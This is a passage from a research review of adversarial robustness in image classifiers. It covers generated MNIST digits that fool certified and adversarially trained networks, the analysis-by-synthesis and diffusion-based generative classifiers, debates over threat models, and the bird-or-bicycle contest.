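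The search targeted digits that the network of Mądry and colleagues would misclassify, so its success does not show that adversarial training made the network worse at classifying generated digits. A search against the undefended network would find different digits, and the adversarially trained network might classify 95 per cent of those correctly.

The certified networks did worse than the undefended ones on the noise-free digits, scoring 18.7 and 13.9 points below their test accuracy. Their certificates did not prevent errors on images designed to fool a different network.

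Pixel noise made almost no difference to the attack on Mądry and colleagues' network, but it greatly reduced the accuracy of most of the others. Accuracy fell from 95.1 to 78.3 per cent for the undefended network of the same design, and from 84.3 to 63.0 per cent for Wong and Kolter's. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times the limit for which Wong and Kolter had trained their network, so the lower figures reflect both the new digits and an ordinary pixel attack.

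### Controls that later experiments supplied in part

Two further measurements would have made the success rates much easier to interpret. The first is the defended network's error on generated digits before any search. Song and colleagues measured accuracy on real test digits, but generated digits may differ from those in ways that cause errors even without an attack. If Wong and Kolter's network misclassified 2 per cent of unsearched digits, about the same as for real ones, the failures could be attributed to the search, whereas a rate of 30 per cent would mean the search added much less. The second is how people label the same unsearched digits, which would show how often the generator draws the wrong digit. That rate is needed to estimate robustness from v.

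Dunn and colleagues found that Wong and Kolter's network misclassified digits from an ordinary GAN far less often than digits from a generator given extra training to fool it, though they gave no rate. People saw the requested digit in 66 per cent of the misclassified images from the ordinary GAN, and in 80 per cent of those from the generator with extra training. About a third of the network's apparent mistakes on the ordinary GAN's images were therefore images that did not show the requested digit. The higher percentage after extra training is what one would expect if that training added more mistakes by the network than by the generator.

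The other missing measurement is the success rate of the same attack on an undefended network. Without it, we can't tell from a success rate of 86.6 per cent whether the defence helped, hurt or made no difference. When Dunn and colleagues ran their own attack on an undefended network, the label share was 90 per cent, ten points higher than for Wong and Kolter's. They concluded that adversarial digits were about ten percentage points harder to generate against the certified network. But their figure is also a share of images that had already fooled the network, so the real difference in difficulty could be much larger or smaller.

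The search for each pair of requested digit and wrong answer stopped after 200 misread images or 100 seconds. In that time it found no requested 0 that the certified network read as a 1. A limit like this at least allows an attack to fail, whereas a search with unlimited restarts either finds an image or never ends.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, reran the search of Song and colleagues on four MNIST network designs, with both ordinary and PGD training. They reported no labels from people, so their success rate is probably q, the share of searches that fooled the network, rather than v.

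| Design | PGD, ordinary training (per cent) | PGD, PGD training | Generative search, ordinary training | Generative search, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0 | 5.9 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
| B | 100.0 | 36.2 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| C | 100.0 | 9.6 | 74.2 | 87.8 |
| D | 91.7 | 81.1 | 67.7 | 44.5 |

PGD training protected designs A, B and C well against PGD but not against the generative search, which succeeded slightly more often on the trained networks. For design D, the only one without convolutional layers, PGD training hardly helped against PGD but reduced the success rate of the generative search by 23 points. The results for three of the four designs suggest that adversarial training does not help against the generative search, but the missing labels make this uncertain, since an image that really shows the wrong digit also counts as a success.

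Wang and colleagues needed at least two and a half minutes to generate 1,000 images with the search against design A, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD. They attribute the difference to running several searches per image. That can't account for all of it, because each search also ran for 200 steps instead of PGD's 20, and every step passed through the generator as well as the classifier.

Their transfer results also suggest how much the labels matter. Images that they built against design A fooled an ordinarily trained network of design C 23.8 per cent of the time. In the experiment of Song and colleagues, the two undefended networks misclassified only 4.9 and 7.3 per cent of the noise-free digits, after people had removed the images that did not show the requested digit. The networks and generators differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if a generator produces an 8 when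 asked for another digit, any good classifier will label it an 8, and unless people remove the image, it counts as an error for every such classifier.

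## 2018: the same network under other distances, and a classifier built from generative models

Song and colleagues caused the network of Mądry and colleagues to misclassify digits that need not resemble any test image. In the same week of May 2018, Lukas Schott, Jonas Rauber, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel posted a study of small changes to test images, measured by several distances. They found the network about as robust under L∞ as its creators had reported, but little more robust than an undefended network under L2 and less robust than one under L0. They also built a classifier from generative models, which did much better under L2 and L0 but failed under L∞ unless it first rounded its input to black and white.

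### Two measures and many attacks

Schott and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed ε for each distance: 0.3 for L∞, 1.5 for L2 and 12 pixels for L0. Because they worried that the choice of ε could bias a comparison, they also looked for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each test image, and reported the median size of these changes. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack counts as 0, and one on which every attack fails counts as infinity.

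Suppose the smallest changes for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.34, 0.4 and infinity. The median is 0.34, and the accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 60 per cent, because three of the five images need a larger change than that. The median is also the ε at which accuracy falls to one half.

Because any one attack can miss a smaller change, Schott and colleagues ran ten attacks for the L2 distance alone on Mądry and colleagues' network, and kept the smallest change found for each image. Some attacks used the network's gradient, some estimated it by comparing the network's scores on slightly different images, and others used only the predicted labels. No single attack worked best on every classifier, and the combination often did better than the best individual attack.

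### The L2 and L0 weaknesses

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, L2 | Median distance | Accuracy at ε = 1.5 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, a gradient attack | 9.0 | 91 |
| Iterated gradient steps | 4.8 | 88 |
| The same with estimated gradients | 3.4 | 88 |
| Images built on other networks | 3.7 | 94 |
| Pointwise attack | 1.9 | 71 |
| Boundary attack | 1.4 | 37 |
| Smallest change from any attack | 1.4 | 35 |

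Mądry and colleagues had tested their network under L2 with PGD, and their plot showed a median adversarial perturbation above 5. They remarked that changes of 4.5 were already large enough to confuse a person. The boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps after which the image is still misclassified. It found a median of 1.4. An undefended network had a median of 1.1, so adversarial training had added very little robustness under L2.

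The gap between 5 and 1.4 is a case of gradient masking, plausibly caused by the network's threshold filters. The filters give blank pixels a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no signal to change them. Under L∞ this hardly matters, because a change of 0.3 is too small to cross the threshold. But an L2 budget of 1.5 allows an attack to raise two blank pixels from 0 to 1 (a distance of √2, or about 1.41) or change nine pixels by 0.5 each. The boundary attack can find such changes because it doesn't follow the gradient.

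For L0, Schott and colleagues devised the pointwise attack. It adds black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then restores the changed pixels one by one wherever the answer stays wrong. The median number of changed pixels needed to fool the network of Mądry and colleagues was 4 out of 784, compared with 9 for the undefended network. When up to 12 pixels could be changed, the Mądry network's accuracy was 0 per cent and the undefended network's was 19 per cent. Each of the Mądry network's three working filters covers a single pixel, so the network may not average over neighbouring pixels, which would dampen an isolated speck.

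### How the choice of ε decides the ranking

A standard network that rounds its input kept 64 per cent accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.3, against 88 per cent for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Both had a median adversarial distance of 0.34, so the accuracy of the adversarially trained network must have fallen from 88 per cent to about 50 between 0.3, the limit used in its training, and 0.34.

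A third classifier, described in the next part, had a median adversarial distance of 0.44 and 77 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.3, 11 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues. At 0.35 the order reverses, because the adversarially trained network's accuracy is below 50 per cent and the third classifier's is still above it. People see digits the same way at both values, so a ranking at one ε is weak evidence of which network is generally more robust.

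Like Song and colleagues, Schott and colleagues then made new images instead of altering test images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of one digit to at least 0.9. Both the undefended network and the adversarially trained one became this confident about images that people could not recognise as anything. This shows that a network can pass its L∞ test and still be very confident about unrecognisable images, although these images are not unrestricted adversarial examples, because people can't label them.

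### Analysis by synthesis

An ordinary classifier learns to tell digits apart and can ignore anything in an image that doesn't help with this. A generative classifier instead learns what each digit looks like, by modeling the probability p(x | y) of every image x given the digit y. If all digits are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the most likely digit is the one with the highest p(x | y). An image that doesn't look like any digit should get a low p(x | y) for all ten.

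Schott and colleagues called their version analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each has an encoder, which turns an image into a latent code of only eight numbers, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Computing p(x | y) exactly would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes, so they trained each model to maximise a lower bound on its logarithm. The bound is higher when the reconstruction is accurate and lower when the code is unusual.

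At test time an attacker could fool the encoders, which are ordinary neural networks. ABS therefore searches each decoder's codes directly, by gradient descent, for the one that best explains the image. Up to a constant, the score of digit y is

s(x, y) = −min over z of [ ½‖z‖² + ‖G(z, y) − x‖² / 2σ² ]

where G(z, y) is the image that the decoder for y makes from code z, and σ sets how much the reconstruction error counts. The first term is small for typical codes and the second for faithful reconstructions. ABS answers with the highest-scoring digit, after multiplying each score by a factor close to 1 that Schott and colleagues tuned on the training images. Defense-GAN also searched a generator for the nearest image, but it passed the result to an ordinary classifier, and ABS has none.

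For example, the decoder for 3 might produce an image at an L2 distance of 4 from the input, while no other decoder can get closer than 6. If the codes behind these images are about equally typical, ABS classifies the input as a 3.

This design leads to a simple robustness bound. Let r be the distance from the image to the best reconstruction of the right digit, and d the distance to the nearest image that any wrong decoder can make. An attack of L2 size ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε. Leaving out the penalty on codes, the answer can't change as long as

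r + ε < d − ε, or equivalently ε < (d − r)/2

In the example, no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. The full bound keeps the penalty for the right digit's code and gives every wrong digit the smallest possible penalty.

The guaranteed L2 distance averaged 0.69 over the MNIST test set, compared with the 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko had earlier reached with a specially trained network. Schott and colleagues called their figure an estimate. It is weaker than the certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues or Wong and Kolter because it relies on a search to find d. If the search misses a closer image from a wrong decoder, d and the guarantee come out too large. Under L∞, the same approach gave a median of only 0.06.

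### ABS under three distances

Schott and colleagues tested two versions of ABS with the same trained weights. The binary version first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with every training image and assigns it the label of the closest one.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (per cent) | L∞: median, accuracy at 0.3 | L2: median, accuracy at 1.5 | L0: median, accuracy at 12 |
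|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1 | 0.08, 0% | 1.1, 8% | 9, 19% |
| Network with rounded input | 98.5 | 0.34, 64% | 0.9, 3% | 11, 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 0.19, 22% | 1.5, 53% | 10, 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8 | 0.34, 88% | 1.4, 35% | 4, 0% |
| ABS | 99.0 | 0.23, 8% | 2.3, 80% | 22, 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 0.44, 77% | 1.3, 39% | 36, 82% |

Schott and colleagues described their approach as state of the art under all three distances, but that claim depends on combining the results of both versions. Plain ABS has by far the best L2 result but very low accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.3. Binary ABS has the highest L∞ median, but under L2 it is about as weak as the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the plain nearest-neighbour classifier beats both.

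Plain ABS fails under L∞ because it compares images by adding up squared differences over all pixels. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.3 moves the image by an L2 distance of 8.4, several times the median of 2.3. Rounding removes most of these changes before the comparison. Under L2, though, rounding can help the attacker, because moving a pixel by only 0.1, from 0.45 to 0.55, changes its rounded value by 1.

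The smallest image changes that caused errors also looked different for ABS. For the undefended network they were almost invisible, and for the network of Mądry and colleagues they were easy to see but made little sense. For ABS they often turned the digit partly into another one, so a person might be unsure which digit it was.

In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tested agreement with people directly. They started from noise and adjusted an image until two classifiers gave different answers, then asked people what they saw. At most one of the classifiers can agree with a person, so each response counts against at least one of them, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the true label beforehand. This avoids a problem in the experiment by Song and colleagues, who chose every image because one particular network had misclassified it. According to *Score-Based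 Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021), generative classifiers matched people's answers best.

### A stronger attack on ABS

ABS finds its codes by a search, so there is no simple formula for how its scores change with the pixels. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and built an attack specifically for ABS, but that attack was less effective than the boundary attack. At an L2 distance of 1.5, ABS kept 85 per cent accuracy against the custom attack and 83 per cent against the boundary attack.

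*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) computes a better gradient. Its method lets the search for the code finish, then runs it backwards for five steps and forwards again. Five steps are few enough to differentiate through, so the method can calculate how the final code would shift if a pixel changed. The older approach misses this effect because it treats the code as fixed.

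They tested their own version of ABS on two pairs of classes, the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and planes and horses from CIFAR-10. For the digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, their attack needed an average L2 change of 2.4 with eight-number codes, compared with 3.1 for the older approach. With 32-number codes it needed 1.9 or 2.0, compared with 2.7. The larger codes improved the generator but made the classifier worse, because the decoders became so flexible that the one for 3 could draw a passable 5. Restricting the search to common codes brought no significant improvement.

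The attack weakened ABS, but Chen, Xie and Zhu still rated its robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training. Getting ABS to work beyond MNIST was a larger obstacle. In a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, it classified only 54 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that the binary version can't handle colour images and that ABS would be hard to scale to many classes because it needs a separate model and search for each one.

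### Why success on MNIST did not carry over

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) examined whether better generative models would solve this. They used flow models, which transform an image into a code through reversible steps and can therefore compute p(x | y) exactly. One model reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure was 56.8 per cent without changes that gave the label more influence.

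The training objective explains the difficulty. A generative model is scored on how well it predicts pixels, and describing a CIFAR-10 image takes over 10,000 bits. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to reduces that by at most 3.3 bits, so a model can become an excellent generator while barely using the label.

Fetaya and colleagues also let the model reject images whose likelihood fell below a threshold, and adapted the boundary attack to avoid rejection. The adapted attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image while staying above the threshold. It never succeeded on MNIST at an L2 distance of 1.5, but always succeeded on CIFAR-10 at a distance of only 33/255. The MNIST result overstates the model's robustness, because the original boundary attack, which did not try to avoid rejection, had fooled the classifier undetected on 36 to 43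 per cent of images.

To find out how the two datasets differed, they blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A half-and-half blend of a 3 and a 7 is not a digit, and the MNIST model usually rejected such images. Every blend passed the threshold for only 0.5 per cent of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs, so the attack could move from one class to another without falling below the threshold. The CIFAR-10 model even assigned the blends a slightly higher likelihood, on average, than the real photographs.

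They then replaced the blank backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98 per cent of these images correctly, but blends again became as acceptable as real images. Since the digits were no harder to recognise, much of the good behaviour on MNIST seems to have come from the blank background. Most MNIST pixels are easy to predict once the digit is known, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat reveals little about where the cat is or what surrounds it.

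Fetaya and colleagues proved with an artificial example that even a nearly perfect generative model can be open to attack. In their example, which has 784 dimensions, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01, and a small share, say 4 per cent, lies inside the ball of radius 1. Most of class 1 lies far away, but 0.4 per cent lies inside the same ball. A point in the ball is therefore ten times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1.

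Suppose a model has learned class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell together. In 784 dimensions the ball holds only about 1/2,400 of that volume, so the model puts only that fraction of class 0 there and classifies points in the ball as class 1 with odds of about ten to one. An attacker can get a wrong answer by moving almost any point of class 0 inwards by 0.01. The move also raises the model's likelihood, so a likelihood threshold can't catch it. With enough dimensions, the model's overall error can be arbitrarily small. This contrived example doesn't show that real images are arranged this way, but it rules out a general guarantee based on how well a model fits the data.

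Two years later Schott and Yang Song, who had each led one of the two MNIST studies of May 2018, worked with Zimmermann and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 problem. They built a classifier from a score-based model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Its accuracy was 95.04 per cent, close to the 95.42 per cent of an ordinary network. PGD reduced this to zero at an L∞ distance of 8/255 and at an L2 distance of 0.5. They could attack only 216 images, because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes.

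This model gave blended images lower likelihoods than real ones, so accepting blends can't fully explain the failure. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested two other reasons. Straight-line distance between images is a useful guide to similarity on MNIST but a poor one for photographs. Their model's codes were also as large as the images, and small codes had been more robust in the attack on ABS.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

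Generative classifiers did better on CIFAR-10 once researchers used diffusion models, close relatives of the score-based model, in a different way. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. In Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, the classifier adds known noise to the input, tells the model to assume each class in turn, and measures how well it predicts the noise. If E(y) is the weighted squared error for class y, averaged over many noise levels, then

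p(y | x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σ exp(−E(k))

where the sum runs over all classes k. With two classes and errors of 10 and 12, the first gets a probability of 88 per cent.

This plain version kept 35.94 per cent accuracy at an L∞ distance of 8/255. A second version changes each pixel's value by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the model, then classifies it. Chen and colleagues compared both with earlier defences on 512 images from CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their values.

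| Classifier | Clean (per cent) | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, 2021 | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Diffusion classifier with clean-up | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training for L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |

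The adversarially trained networks do well under the distance used in training and worse under others, the same pattern that Schott and colleagues found on MNIST. The diffusion classifier, which was never trained on attacks, does not show this pattern.

Its figures need some caution, however. The shifting attack did not change the plain version's accuracy, which may mean that the attack was too weak. The 75.67 per cent comes from an attack that ignores the clean-up step when computing gradients, and a similar shortcut had led to ABS being overestimated. Chen and colleagues compared the shortcut with the exact gradient and found almost no difference, 69.92 per cent against 69.53, but they only had enough memory to do this for one clean-up step, and the full version uses five.

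They also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would keep 100 per cent accuracy. That model is fitted to the test images too, so it has in effect stored a clean copy of every image it must classify, and the result is weak evidence about accuracy on new photographs. A follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), sought proofs of robustness for diffusion classifiers instead of relying on attacks alone.

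Defences that use a diffusion model only to clean up images for an ordinary classifier have fared worse. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients to cut the accuracy of one, DiffPure, from 71.29 to 44.53 per cent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later evaluation that also controlled the random noise in such defences and reduced accuracy to 16.8 per cent.

Some recent work on diffusion classifiers studies image changes that no attacker chose. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports advantages over ordinary classifiers when test images differ from the training data in realistic ways, and *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) applies diffusion classifiers to faces. Their main drawback is the computation needed for each image. With ten classes and 1,000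 noise levels, a standard diffusion model would have to run 10,000 times to classify one image. Chen and colleagues cut this tenfold by predicting the noise for all classes at once, but the computation is still "impractically high" according to the 2025 study.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to train a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that this gives some robustness, though less than the best adversarial training. The competitive entries on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). That study uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra images and guide the network's internal features, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary network.

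## 2018 to 2019: why the guarantees did not cover generated digits, and whether they should have

The certificates did not cover the digits that Song and colleagues generated because a new handwritten digit almost always lies far from existing ones under L∞. This distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, so two 3s are within 0.1 of each other only if all 784 pixels agree to within 0.1. Two people hardly ever put ink on exactly the same pixels. If one image has full ink at a pixel where the other is blank, the distance is 1, however alike the digits look.

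In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each MNIST training image to the nearest training image of a different digit. The smallest distance was 0.737, and no test image was closer than 0.812 to a training image of a different digit. They did not compare images of the same digit, but those also differ wherever one has ink and the other is blank.

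The gaps between different digits leave room for certificates. Training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart in L∞ distance, so balls of radius 0.3 around them cannot overlap, and one classifier can be right throughout every ball. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this, using a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member. For example, a known 3 is at least 0.737 from every other digit. If an attacker changes it by 0.36, it is still at most 0.36 from the 3s and at least 0.377 from everything else, so the classifier still labels it a 3.

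Their proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. If it has only the training images, a new 3 might be 0.95 from the nearest training 3 and 0.90 from the nearest training 8, and the classifier would label it an 8. A classifier can therefore have a perfect guarantee around the training images and still misclassify any number of new digits.

The guarantee doesn't apply to generated digits because they are too far from the training images, but that distance doesn't explain why the networks misclassify them. The test digits are also new handwriting and presumably lie outside the balls around the training images, yet Wong and Kolter's network classifies 98.2 per cent of them correctly.

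### Why the networks misread the new digits

Song and colleagues adapted the argument Goodfellow and colleagues used for FGSM. They assumed that the network's score for a generated image is roughly a weighted sum of the m entries of the latent code. If the weights are about 1 in size, moving every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about ε·m. They argued that this is enough to change the network's answer when m is large.

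Whether a change of ε·m is large depends on how much the score normally varies. The entries of a latent code are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so for weights w the score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The attack changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is at most ε√m · ‖w‖₂. For m = 128 entries and ε = 0.1, the change is at most 1.13 standard deviations.

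If the network misreads 2 per cent of random digits before any search, a score has to fall 2.05 standard deviations below average to cause an error. After a shift of 1.13 standard deviations, a fall of 0.92 is enough, which happens for about 18 per cent of starting codes. If the linear approximation is right, small shifts would therefore fail from most starting codes, and the attack would depend on larger shifts or restarts, both of which the search used by Song and colleagues allowed.

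They also assumed a perfect generator and a network that classifies every randomly generated digit correctly. Taken literally, these assumptions mean nobody could fool the network, because a shifted code is itself a possible random code. The argument works only if the network already makes some mistakes on randomly generated digits.

Song and colleagues used their random-matrix bound to argue that the classifier was more likely to be at fault than the generator. As stated, that bound is looser than a much simpler one. If m inputs each change by at most ε and no weight is larger than K, no output can change by more than εKm, whether or not the weights are independent. This gives 128εK for the generator and 784εK for the classifier, compared with 144εK and 1,613εK under the random-matrix bound.

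If the weights were independent and averaged zero, their effects would partly cancel, and the generator's limit would drop to about 16εK, while the classifier's would stay at 784εK. A real generator's weights do not meet these conditions, because a code entry that thickens a stroke darkens a whole row of neighbouring pixels together. For a given K, the bound is also the same for every network with 784 inputs and ten outputs, including those trained to resist attacks.

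In their conclusion, Song and colleagues blamed covariate shift, a mismatch between the images a network trained on and the images it later receives. Ordinary training lowers the average error on images like those in the training set and guarantees nothing about others. This explanation is true of any unfamiliar image, so it does not predict which ones a network will misclassify. The digits that Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified were just as unfamiliar to an undefended network of the same design, which classified nearly all of them correctly.

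### Generated digits as ordinary mistakes

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) offered a simpler account, that images like these are the same kind of mistake counted in ordinary test error. The paper starts from the idea that realistic images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images. A digit has 784 pixel values but varies in only a few ways, such as slant, size and thickness. PGD can leave the surface because it can change pixels in any combination, while a search through latent codes moves along it.

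Testing this required a dataset whose surface is known exactly, so they made one. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula. They also used the existing datasets EMNIST (a larger collection of handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces). For these, they had to approximate the surface by training a separate generator for each class.

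They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each training set size, and attacked them in two ways. One was PGD with ε = 0.3. The other turned a test image into a latent code, moved each entry by up to 0.3 to raise the network's loss, and generated a new image from the changed code. This second attack counted as valid only if the original class remained the most probable one for the new image. That condition resembles the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, but uses probability instead of human judgement.

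PGD moved images off the surface almost at right angles to it. On FONTS, the realistic letter nearest to an attacked image was nearly always the one PGD had started from. The latent attack made changes with some meaning, such as removing the tail of an 8, and was much harder to carry out successfully.

As the training sets grew, the test error and the latent attack's success rate fell together. The two were closely linked on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. More training data had little effect on PGD's success rate, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues concluded that resisting the latent attack is essentially the same as generalising well, and that resisting PGD is largely separate. They also found that adversarial training needs roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same clean accuracy, because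 the network has to learn the attack's noise patterns as well as the letters.

This account fits the MNIST results better than Song and colleagues' explanations do. Certificates and PGD training protect against changes that move an image off the surface, but neither gives a network more examples of how people write digits. That would explain why Wong and Kolter's much stronger certificate did not lower the attack's success rate.

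The fit is only approximate. Workers could tell the generated digits from real ones more than three-quarters of the time, so those digits were not quite on the surface. Stutz and colleagues compared networks of one design trained on more or less data, so their results are not direct evidence about certified networks. They also relied on each class's generator to keep the label right, without having anyone label the attacked images. They acknowledged that some of the generator's images were not strictly realistic.

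Calling the images ordinary mistakes also understates how easily an attacker can find them. Test error weights each digit by how often it occurs, but an attacker can search for the failures directly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one input in 100 million.

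### What the defences had promised

Nobody disputed that the certificates remained true, but there was disagreement over whether the attack counted against them. Song and colleagues wrote that it did not break the original defence, since the threat model was different, but they also wrote in their abstract that the generated images can "bypass" certified defences. The reviewer who called the comparison somewhat misleading wanted their paper to state outright that this was not a fair evaluation of the defences.

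In the reviewer's view, a defence fails only if it doesn't do what its creators said it would. Wong and Kolter's guarantee covered changes of up to 0.1 to a given image, and no generated digit contradicts it. They could hardly have claimed more, because a proof needs a mathematical description of the images it covers, and there is no formula for every image that people would read as a 3. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the ball around an image as a threat model, not as a complete theory of what looks similar.

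Limiting attacks to small changes also has a practical advantage. Images inside a small ball around the original image keep its label, so a computer can score any number of attacks without people labeling the images. Gilmer and colleagues accept this point, explaining that Goodfellow and colleagues meant small-change attacks as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

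They reply that the hope failed, since the best defences trained directly on the quantity used to evaluate them, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. Another reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper thought the wider definition more reasonable because they saw no inherent reason why an adversarial example should start from an existing image.

### Attackers who need no starting image

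Gilmer and colleagues argued that security research should begin with what real attackers can do and what is easiest for them. They counted well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen image and can change it only by a small ε. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

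| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input with the required content | Spam or malware |
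| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated boxing match will accept a visibly cropped picture, and spammers design their images from scratch. Researchers often used stop signs to motivate defences against small changes, but an attacker can knock the sign over instead. The digits of Song and colleagues belong in the fourth row because each has to read as a 3 but need not be any particular 3.

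Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check that they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered test images until the network gets one wrong. Any defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images makes this easier. Wong and Kolter's certified network misreads 1.80 per cent of unaltered digits, compared with 1.07 per cent for the ordinary network, so an attacker would need about 56 digits on average to find an error, rather than about 93.

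They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network in ways that leave the digit readable. In one attack, they could change any pixel more than two steps from a dark one by any amount, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

The background attack shows how much people's judgement can differ from any pixel distance. Its changes were so large that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. No classifier could label every image in such a ball correctly, so a larger ε would not have solved the problem.

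Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the paper's argument. In a separate passage he wrote that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. FGSM finds errors that occupy no volume in the space of images, but anyone can exploit them. He suggested choosing between defences according to how often an attacker is likely to be present.

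In Wong and Kolter's results for ε = 0.1, certified training adds 0.73 percentage points of error on clean digits. Under the worst small-change attack, it removes at least 75.86 points, the difference between 81.68 and 5.82 per cent. The certified network therefore makes fewer errors overall once about 1 per cent of inputs are attacks of this kind. For another defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the break-even point was 7.1 per cent. If attackers submit new digits instead, this calculation does not justify the extra clean error.

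The best defence of research on small changes is Carlini and colleagues' argument that it sets a minimum standard. Real cases for the first row of the table have also appeared since. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks on AI systems that people trust to judge pictures, where the harm depends on the user noticing nothing wrong. They agree that simpler tricks often suffice elsewhere.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. Wong and Kolter's theorem is correct, but a certificate at ε = 0.1 can't show whether the network is safer to use, because that depends on what attackers can submit.

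### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018 a group from Google and OpenAI tried to base a contest on the wider threat model. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) invited attackers to submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings and the output of generative models.

The rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* addressed several weaknesses in earlier evaluations. Attackers had the full code and weights of each defence. A defence could abstain on at most 20 per cent of a private set of clean images, so it could not win by abstaining too often. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days, with smaller prizes for the teams that broke the others.

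In the contest, a picture counted only if every human labeller agreed on what it showed. Song and colleagues had required agreement from only a majority of five workers. All five agreed on only about half of the generated images, so the contest's rule would have excluded many of them. The rule would still have done little to protect a defence, since an attacker needed only one valid picture.

The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks: 1,000 images with small L∞ changes, 1,000 rotated and shifted by an attacker, and 100 with small L2 changes. According to the project page for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a standard network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6 per cent on the L∞ images and 4.0 per cent on the L2 images. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100 per cent on every set. For all these scores, the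 network could abstain on a fifth of the images.

The organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, and the project page records nothing further. The warm-up result is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks because the attacks were fixed in advance. The organisers had warned that defences might be tailored to those attacks and fail against others.

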